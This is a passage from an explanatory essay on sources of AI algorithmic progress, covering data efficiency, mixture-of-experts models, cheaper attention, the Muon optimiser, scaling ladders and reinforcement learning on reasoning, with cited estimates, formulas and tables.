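If Millidge is right, a compute slowdown would take away less of what drove past progress than the work on scale-dependent algorithms suggests. It is unclear whether the gains from better data can continue. Most of the datasets in the 2019–2025 experiment are selections from the same web archive, which limits how much better they can get. Paying experts to write examples avoids this limit, but it is expensive and tends to improve only the skills the examples cover. Millidge took the need for so much tailored data as a reason to expect human-level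 AI somewhat later.

### How much text people need

People learn language from far less text than models do. Suppose that someone hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years, and that three words make about four tokens:

$$30{,}000 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 220 \text{ million words} \approx 290 \text{ million tokens}$$

Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 4,800 times the person's 290 million. That ratio depends on an assumed daily word count. It would be about 14,000 at 10,000 words a day and about 1,400 at 100,000. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public dataset, has 3.8 trillion tokens, about 13,000 times the person's total.

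Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, which is close to this human total, and their models were still very weak by current standards. If their estimated fivefold gain carried over to large models, it would close about a fifth of the 4,800-fold gap on a logarithmic scale.

The gap shows that a system can learn to speak and reason without reading trillions of words, but not that developers could make language models thousands of times more data-efficient. People also learn from sight, touch and the results of their own actions, which the calculation does not include, and evolution shaped the brain before any of this learning began. Models need some of their extra text because they learn about far more subjects and languages than any one person does.

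People need much less text than models do, but they may use a similar amount of compute. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way, it does about 6 × 10²³ in 20 years, which is close to the compute used to train Chinchilla. On this assumption, people do far more processing for each word than models do. A training method that copied them might relieve a data shortage without reducing the compute needed for training.

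## Changes to model architecture and training methods

Besides improving data, researchers change the model's architecture and the way training adjusts its parameters. These changes can save training compute, inference compute (the computation needed to run the finished model) or memory. When training compute is fixed, only savings in training compute raise capability directly. The others help indirectly, because a company that needs fewer chips to serve its customers has more left for training. They also reduce the resources that reinforcement learning needs, since the model has to generate many attempts at each task.

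### Mixture-of-experts models

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters and does most of the computation. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this part with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router. The router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

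The model therefore has many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Only the parameters in use, called active parameters, count as N in the 6ND rule for training compute.

Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion per token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 384 experts, of which a router picks 12 for each token, and one more expert that processes every token. Training the model on a trillion tokens took about 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A dense model with 6.1 billion parameters took about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to train on the same text, because it uses all of its parameters for every token.

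Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and fitted a formula for the compute-equivalent gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones. To test the formula's prediction of a more than sevenfold gain, they compared a mixture-of-experts model, Ling-mini-beta, with a larger dense model. The two finished with losses about 0.01 apart, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a range of benchmarks against 44.0 for the dense model. Some individual scores differed much more, with Ling-mini-beta 16 points higher on a programming test and 12 points lower on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

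With experts of near-optimal size, the fitted formula reduces to roughly

$$G \approx (A + 0.016)^{\,1.025 - 0.0761 \log_{10} C}$$

where G is the gain and A is the share of experts that each token uses. (Tian and colleagues do not state the bases of their logarithms. Base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size reproduce their sevenfold prediction.) It gives these gains:

| Share of experts used | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
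|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9× | 4.0× | 5.6× |
| 3.1% | 4.6× | 7.2× | 11.5× |
| 1% | 6.1× | 10.6× | 18× |

The experiments behind the formula used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Ling-mini-beta supports one figure in the middle column, and the right-hand column is an extrapolation.

At a share of 3.1 percent, the gain rises about 1.26-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Without any new invention, that adds about 18 percent a year to efficiency if compute grows fivefold a year, but only about 4 percent if it grows 1.5-fold.

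Using ever smaller shares of experts may bring little further gain. At 10²² FLOP, the gain in the formula levels off at about 14-fold however many experts the model has, so a developer already using 3.1 percent of experts could at most double its gain. Frontier developers have been moving toward smaller shares for some time. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5 percent.

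#### How large the gain really is

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) had earlier predicted much larger gains, 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵. The paper's largest runs used less than 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual approximation, so the second figure is an extrapolation of at least five orders of magnitude. Tian and colleagues attribute part of the difference to having chosen training settings for each compute budget, whereas the earlier team used the same settings throughout. The earlier team's models also used a smaller share of their experts.

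The constant twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed is an upper estimate from a survey of published comparisons. In theory, the advantage may not grow with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not the exponents, so the advantage would stay about the same as compute grew. The sevenfold figure has the best support of the three, because Tian and colleagues predicted it from small runs and then checked it with a much larger one. But that run is the only check, and the data come from one company.

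A 2022 study concluded that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models disappears at large enough sizes, after training every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Both later teams argue that large mixture-of-experts models need more text than that to do well. According to the formulas that Tian and colleagues fitted, the best mixture-of-experts model at 10²² FLOP trains on about 1.8 times as much text as the best dense model. The method saves compute partly by using more data, which makes it less attractive if text runs short.

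Mixture-of-experts models save both training and inference compute, but they need more memory. Ling-mini-beta stores almost three times as many parameters as the dense model it matched. The sevenfold figure also covers only arithmetic and excludes the time chips spend passing tokens between experts. In one of Krajewski and colleagues' timed runs, splitting each expert into eight parts worked best. With 16 parts, the added routing time outweighed the benefit of the finer division.

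### Cheaper attention

Attention compares each token with all the tokens before it, so a passage of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. Doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons but only doubles the rest of the computation.

How much this matters depends on the model's width, d, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. A typical dense layer has about 12d² parameters and therefore needs about 24d² operations per token. Comparing a token with an average of n/2 earlier ones and combining the results takes about 2nd operations more. The ratio is

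$$\frac{2nd}{24d^2} = \frac{n}{12d}$$

For a model with a width of 8,192, this gives:

| Length of passage (tokens) | Comparisons, relative to all other computation |
|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.08 |
| 131,072 | 1.3 |
| 1,048,576 | 10.7 |

With sequences of 8,192 tokens, removing attention's comparisons between tokens would cut training compute by less than 8 percent. More efficient attention can save a lot of compute when developers train on very long documents or long chains of reasoning, but very little when they pre-train on short passages. The comparisons take a larger share of compute in mixture-of-experts models, where the rest of the model uses less.

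#### Storing less for each token

When a model generates text, it stores a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token in every layer, so that it does not have to calculate them again. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers of width 8,192, this comes to about 2 megabytes per token, or 258 gigabytes for a passage of 131,072 tokens. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and several designs save memory by having heads share what they store:

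| Design | What each layer stores per token | Memory for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | Keys and values for each of 64 heads | 258 GB |
| Grouped-query attention | One set for every eight heads | 32 GB |
| Latent attention | One compressed vector of 512 numbers | 8 GB |
| Multi-query attention | One set for all heads | 4 GB |

Latent attention uses a learned compression to store the keys and values as a short vector, then recovers each head's keys and values from it. The heads can therefore differ more freely than when they all share one set.

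These designs do little to improve capability at fixed training compute. Josephson estimates the training gain from multi-query attention at about 1x, which means no improvement. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that had enough memory, and it became valuable later, when larger models ran short of memory.

#### Comparing fewer tokens

If sparse attention compares each token with only 2,048 earlier ones, a passage of 131,072 tokens needs about 32 times fewer comparisons than with full attention. But if the model selects those tokens by scoring all the earlier ones, the number of scores still grows with the square of the passage's length, although each score can take much less computation than a full comparison. Sparse attention also saves no memory unless the model discards the tokens it does not select.

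Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a table of fixed size, S. For each new token, the model adds the product of its value v and key k to the table, then reads from the table with a query q:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Linear attention stores what the model has read in a table that is the same size after ten tokens as after a million, so each token takes the same amount of memory and computation. Because everything must fit in that table, later entries interfere with earlier ones, which makes it harder to recall an exact name or number from many pages back. LSTMs have a similar limit, but linear attention is much easier to train on many tokens at once.

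Hybrid models combine linear layers with a few ordinary attention layers, which can still look up exact details. If one layer in four is ordinary, the stored keys and values shrink to about a quarter of their original size, or 64 gigabytes in the example. The number of full comparisons also falls to a quarter but still grows with the square of the sequence length.

#### DeepSeek-V3's design

DeepSeek-V3 combined a mixture-of-experts design, latent attention and mixed-precision training. The mixture-of-experts design reduces the number of operations, and latent attention mainly reduces the memory needed to run the model. Mixed-precision training does some of the arithmetic with fewer digits, so each chip can do more operations per second.

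DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about an eleventh as many GPU-hours as the largest Llama 3.1 model's. The Llama model is dense, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. If the two trained on similar amounts of text, DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design could account for most of the difference in GPU-hours. The ratio of GPU-hours is not a compute-equivalent gain, because the chips and the precision of the arithmetic also differed.

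### Optimisers: Muon and AdamW

An optimiser determines how far to move each parameter after each batch of training text. AdamW, the standard choice for most of the past decade, gives each parameter its own step size based on its recent gradients, which show how to change the parameter to reduce the loss. Muon instead calculates the update for each matrix of parameters as a whole. A few directions often dominate the matrix's combined gradient, so Muon evens out the strengths of all the directions to let the weaker ones also contribute to learning.

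It does so by repeating a short calculation about five times. If s is the strength of one direction, each round replaces it with

$$3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

A direction that starts at 1 and another that starts at 0.01 both reach about 0.70 after five rounds, which removes the hundredfold difference between them. The calculation needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly. Developers usually still use AdamW for the parameters that represent individual tokens.

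Muon's promoters claimed that it needs about half the compute of AdamW. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon.

Careful comparisons have found a smaller gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, tuning each one separately. The models had 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on one to eight times as much text per parameter as Chinchilla. The best optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as efficient on the largest. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but no better average benchmark score (66.98 against 67.15). A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at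 7 billion parameters.

The decline may have a fixable cause. In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) argue that weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, matters mainly because it controls the overall size of each matrix and therefore how far a step changes the matrix's direction. Their method, Hyperball, holds that size constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20 to 30 percent more text to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10 percent more to match ordinary Muon. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than its AdamW counterpart. The researchers chose the settings for both of those runs by hand, so part of that difference could come from tuning.

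Muon also takes longer per step than AdamW. The extra work can add less than 10 percent with an efficient implementation, but a basic one can add much more. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) used a basic implementation to train language models with 18 million and 34 million parameters on a single GPU. Muon always performed better when both optimisers processed the same amount of text, but AdamW performed better when both had the same amount of time, because the optimiser took up over half of Muon's training time and less than a tenth of AdamW's. These models are tiny, and the overhead depends heavily on the size of the matrices and batches. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem in models used mainly to generate images, with up to 15 billion parameters. Muon's advantage per step persisted as the models grew, but its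 overhead cancelled some or all of that advantage when the optimisers were compared by training time.

A better optimiser reduces the compute needed to train a model, but not the compute needed to run it. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a 1.3-fold gain equals only about three months of progress.

### Reusing layers and reasoning in hidden states

A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times, where an ordinary model would have new layers each time. If a block with N parameters runs r times, training compute is about

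$$C \approx 6\,r\,N\,D$$

A block with 1 billion parameters that runs four times needs about as much compute as an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, but only a quarter of the memory for parameters. If it performs as well as the larger model, it saves memory but not training compute. It would show a compute-equivalent gain only if it performed better than the larger model after the same number of operations.

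The mixture-of-experts results suggest that a model benefits from having more parameters at the same compute, which counts against looping because a looped model has fewer. Looping might be more useful when text is scarcer than compute, because it spends more computation on each token. If the model has been trained to benefit from extra loops, a developer can also run more of them on hard questions, though this uses more inference compute.

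A related idea is to let models reason in hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a token between layers. Reasoning models usually write out their intermediate steps. Each written token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so it carries at most 17 bits of information, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Feeding the hidden state back into the model could preserve more information and perhaps let the model reach an answer in fewer steps, saving inference compute.

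Training a model that reasons in hidden steps is harder. A transformer can learn from all the tokens in a known passage at once, but it has to compute hidden steps one after another. Human writing provides no examples of hidden steps to imitate, and people cannot read them to check the reasoning. Any saving at inference therefore has to be weighed against slower training. Neither idea yet has a gain curve like the one for mixture-of-experts models.

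### Why gains at small scale often vanish

Many published gains come from comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one. Several optimiser studies used GPT-3's training settings for their AdamW baseline on a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made this baseline up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for some of the new optimisers. Using identical settings for both methods can also be unfair, because different optimisers work best with different settings. Lion, for instance, needs about six times as much weight decay as AdamW.

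Stopping a test early can also give a misleading result. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times as the rate falls, so the optimiser that is ahead halfway through may finish behind.

The gains from separate changes may also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four transformer changes together and, using fitted scaling curves, estimated a combined gain of 1.33-fold, against the 3.55-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Individual training runs gave 2.7-fold, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. On a logarithmic scale, between a fifth and four-fifths of the expected gain remained. With the move from LSTMs to transformers included, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, while the fitted curves gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold.

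The measured benefit of a change can depend on the order in which changes are added. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small language model whose training loss fell from 3.297 to 3.250 with several architectural changes, then to 3.125 with a variant of the Muon optimiser and a different form of weight decay. The optimiser changes produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement, but they were added last, so the experiment does not show how much they would have helped the original architecture.

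Finally, gains can change with scale. A single small test would have been too optimistic about ordinary Muon and too pessimistic about mixture-of-experts models.

### The scaling ladder

Developers can test for these problems with a scaling ladder, a series of training runs of increasing size. At each size, they train models with the old and new methods, tuning the settings separately for each method. They then fit a curve to each method's results, predict the outcome of a larger run, and do that run to check the prediction.

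The results for Muon show why tests at several model sizes are needed. Its gain fell from about 1.4-fold at 130 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. A straight line through these two points on a log-log plot shows no gain at about 3 billion parameters. Two points are too few to trust, but the estimate is broadly consistent with the prediction that Muon would fall slightly behind at 7 billion. The estimate applies only to that version of Muon, and the Hyperball results suggest that a modified version can keep its advantage at larger sizes.

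If each training run uses ten times the compute of the one before, one run at every smaller size adds only about 11 percent to the compute used by the largest. Tuning by trying dozens of settings at each size would take far more. Wen and colleagues therefore searched for the best settings at 12 smaller combinations of model size and data, and fitted formulas to predict them for the largest model. For AdamW, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found by searching at that size.

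*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that learning rates chosen on narrow models became suboptimal for wider models trained with the Muon optimizer. A developer who reused the small model's settings would therefore underestimate Muon's gain at large scale. In that experiment, Muon still performed well enough to make up for the suboptimal learning rate.

Public tests of new methods at increasing scale also stop far below the compute used to train frontier models. The largest run in the 2025 optimiser comparison used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/360,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. AI companies can run much larger tests, but these use chips that could otherwise go to their main training runs.

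A halt in compute growth would make it easier to choose new methods. While training runs keep growing, developers have to choose methods for a scale that nobody has tried. If the largest run stayed the same size, they could compare each new method with results from earlier full-size runs instead of extrapolating. However, each full-size test would take as much compute as training the final model.

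## Reinforcement learning on reasoning, and longer thinking

Changes to architecture and optimisers mostly let a model learn from text with less computation. The biggest recent gain probably came from training models on their own attempts at problems, mainly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR also made it worthwhile for models to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which takes extra inference compute for each answer.

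### The training loop

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts with a pre-trained model. The model writes several solutions, often 16, to the same problem. A program checks each one, for example by comparing the final answer with the known answer or by running tests on the code, and gives it a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the tokens in those that scored below it less likely. The updated model then attempts more problems.

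In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used version from DeepSeek, each solution gets a score called its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the solutions to that problem. If one attempt in four succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The success then gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. A single success in 16 attempts would get 3.87, so rare successes have more influence. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

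Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the key step or to a mistake that the model later corrected. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be 10,000 tokens long. In pre-training, a single token can provide up to 16 bits early on and still provides a few bits later, according to Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative). Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each FLOP as pre-training does.

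### The gain from the first reasoning models

OpenAI introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but disclosed little about its training. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which had similar benchmark scores, and published its training method.

Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 models took much less compute than pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that it took 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained without worked examples of reasoning, or 3.75 percent of the compute for pre-training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1 itself, or 20 percent of pre-training. That looks too high if the two models' reinforcement learning runs were of similar length, since 100,000 hours on DeepSeek's chips would provide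 only about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP even at their full 16-bit speed. By either estimate, the reinforcement learning cost around a million dollars or less.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain from such training, using a curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, was about ninefold. Estimates for other pairs of models and for two sets of mathematics problems ranged from no gain to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. The reasoning models probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were compared with.

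These estimates are rough. The GPT models used for the curve also benefited from better pre-training methods over time, so the curve overstates the value of compute and understates the gain from reasoning. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. And the reasoning models wrote much longer answers, so the tenfold figure combines better training with more inference compute.

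Post-training had produced gains this large before, but earlier ones, such as InstructGPT's, often helped with only some kinds of task, while reasoning training helped more widely. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts across its collection of benchmarks. Most scores rose by more than five percentage points, and only about 10 percent of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The exceptions included creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. But benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with checkable answers, so this comparison probably overstates how broadly reasoning helps in ordinary work.

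### How returns grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large public study of how RLVR scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on another 1,000 from the same collection. The share of attempts that succeeded followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

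$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In 16,000-hour runs with the best recipe, B was about 2, which gives these values:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
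| One-third | 10% |
| 1× | 50% |
| 3× | 90% |
| 10× | 99% |

Once a run has passed the steep part of the curve, further compute adds very little unless the developer also raises the ceiling.

Several changes raised the ceiling. The software that generates solutions and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Doing the last step of both calculations at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A different rule for limiting the size of each update also raised it. Larger batches and longer solutions (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

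Other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. The most useful one let the model write new solutions while the training software was still processing old ones, which kept the chips busy. When Khatri and colleagues combined all the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most reversals barely moved the ceiling but made training less efficient. Evidently, some of the gains in the ceiling that the choices had produced separately overlapped.

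Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and its extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. Developers can therefore compare recipes in short runs before choosing one for a long run, much as they do with the scaling ladder in pre-training. Some recipes that did well in short runs had lower ceilings and fell behind later.

More recent work suggests that predictions are less reliable outside the training subject. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and then for 150 more, and compared the S-curve with a straight line on the same logarithmic axis. Scores for the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while scores for one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas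 forecast mathematics scores fairly well but did worse on coding and planning. The formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so steady gains so far are a poor guide to how close a model is to its ceiling.

The base model also matters. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that Cursor, a coding software company, found that lower pre-training loss led to better results from reinforcement learning. If this holds generally, slower progress in pre-training would reduce what RLVR can add.

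### Better training or longer thinking

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer reasoning, which developers and users must pay for every time they use the model. He compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, one with reasoning training and one probably without. At the same answer length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. But it could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which improved its score much more. If early reasoning training added about 1 percent to training costs, the 30-fold rise in inference was the larger expense.

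Epoch AI looked at the same pair of models and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. On a logarithmic scale, that would split a tenfold gain into two gains of about 3.2-fold each. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because some of the gain that Epoch AI credits to training came from longer answers. Epoch AI measured the effect of training with the new model's extended thinking switched off, but even then the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

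#### Ord's exchange rate

Ord then uses OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, to compare the gains from adding each kind of compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The score rose roughly half as much for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, so going from 20 to 80 percent that way would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. (The scores imply about 4,000 times, so 10,000 is a rough estimate.) The training curve for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, fits this fairly well, rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

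Older studies suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, takes about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Ord's estimate implies that matching it with reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which depends on a few points read from charts whose axes lack absolute numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the budget. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as ordinary GRPO. On their fitted curve, going from 10 to 90 percent of the possible gain takes only nine times the compute. That isn't directly comparable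 with Ord's figure, because they used a much smaller model and tested it on problems like those it had trained on. But their results show that the compute needed for a given gain depends heavily on the recipe and the test, and it may have fallen since o1.

#### Whether the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI also objects that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly, by very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

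Part of this saving comes from distilling a large model's long solutions into a smaller model, or training the large model itself to reach the answer in fewer steps. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Cheaper chips and more efficient attention help too. But distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and models below a certain size probably cannot handle long, varied tasks however well developers train them.

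Because costs are falling, today's capabilities should not stay expensive. This does less to address Ord's concern about the frontier, where each new model may need another large increase in tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

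Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that inference spending can rise because models are doing larger tasks. Suppose a model uses $5 of inference on a task a person would do for $100, and its successor uses $50 on a task a person would do for $1,000. Inference spending has risen tenfold, but the model still costs 5 percent as much as a person. Longer thinking stops being worthwhile only if its cost keeps rising as a share of the human cost, because hiring the person eventually becomes cheaper.

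Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, although some results, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably depended on spending much more relative to the cost of human work. It illustrates the argument with invented numbers and does not measure the trend. One reader proposed testing the argument by comparing how fast inference costs double with how fast time horizons double.

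A shortage of chips would limit longer thinking regardless of price. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for AI agents that work through very long documents and histories. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, once memory and communication between chips are counted, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, a 30-fold increase in tokens per answer would use up a little over two years of growth in capacity, leaving nothing for additional users.

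### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RLVR only makes a model better at using what it learned in pre-training, its gains should run out when the model reliably does everything it could previously do by luck. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

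Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10 percent of its attempts and the second in 1 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 60 percent and never solves the second. Average pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, rises from 5.5 to 30 percent. But if each model gets 256 attempts per problem and needs only one success, the base model scores 96 percent on average, while the trained model scores only 50 percent because it can no longer solve the second problem.

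Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that RLVR-trained models did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but worse with many. This held across several model families, training algorithms and kinds of problem. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, whereas distillation can add new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher.

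The main reply was that the training had been too short. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours and a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in 2026. With 1,024 attempts per problem, their trained models usually did worse than the base models, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 percent. Adding coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. No general rule seems to hold, although gains with many attempts are more common where the base model is weak.

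They also had a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The base model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question and the trained model used 2.66. However, 12.7 percent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model chooses its existing strategies can produce both the gains and the losses in pass@k.

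Pass@k is also flawed at high k because it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64 percent chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which checking the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison between base and trained models.

On current evidence, RLVR mostly makes existing skills more reliable, at least in short training runs on mathematics. This could still produce large practical gains. A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 90 percent of the time completes the task about once in 200 attempts, but at 99 percent per step it succeeds 61 percent of the time. A model that becomes more reliable at familiar steps can therefore complete much longer tasks, which raises its time horizon. Epoch AI also says that scaling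 reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not have done with any amount of inference compute, including many of METR's test tasks.

### Limits on further gains

#### Compute

Reinforcement learning was cheap to expand only while it used little compute. The cost of another tenfold increase depends on how large it already is compared with pre-training:

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pre-training | Increase in total training compute |
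|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09× |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8× |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× |

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the compute used for reinforcement learning would catch up with that of the largest training runs within about a year, and then grow only as fast as total training compute. It thought progress in reasoning might then slow.

The same amount of arithmetic also costs more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because much of the work is generating solutions, which leaves chips waiting for data. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as many chip-hours for the same number of operations.

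#### The supply of tasks

More compute helps only if there are suitable problems to train on. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training tasks. A task consists of instructions and a grader, and often needs an environment for the model to work in, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000.

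Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Training on each task would use an estimated $2,400 of compute, adding about $1.2 billion. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 was about $19 billion. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the harder problem was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. Contractors may use language models to write the tasks they are paid to write themselves, and many copied websites have too many bugs to be useful.

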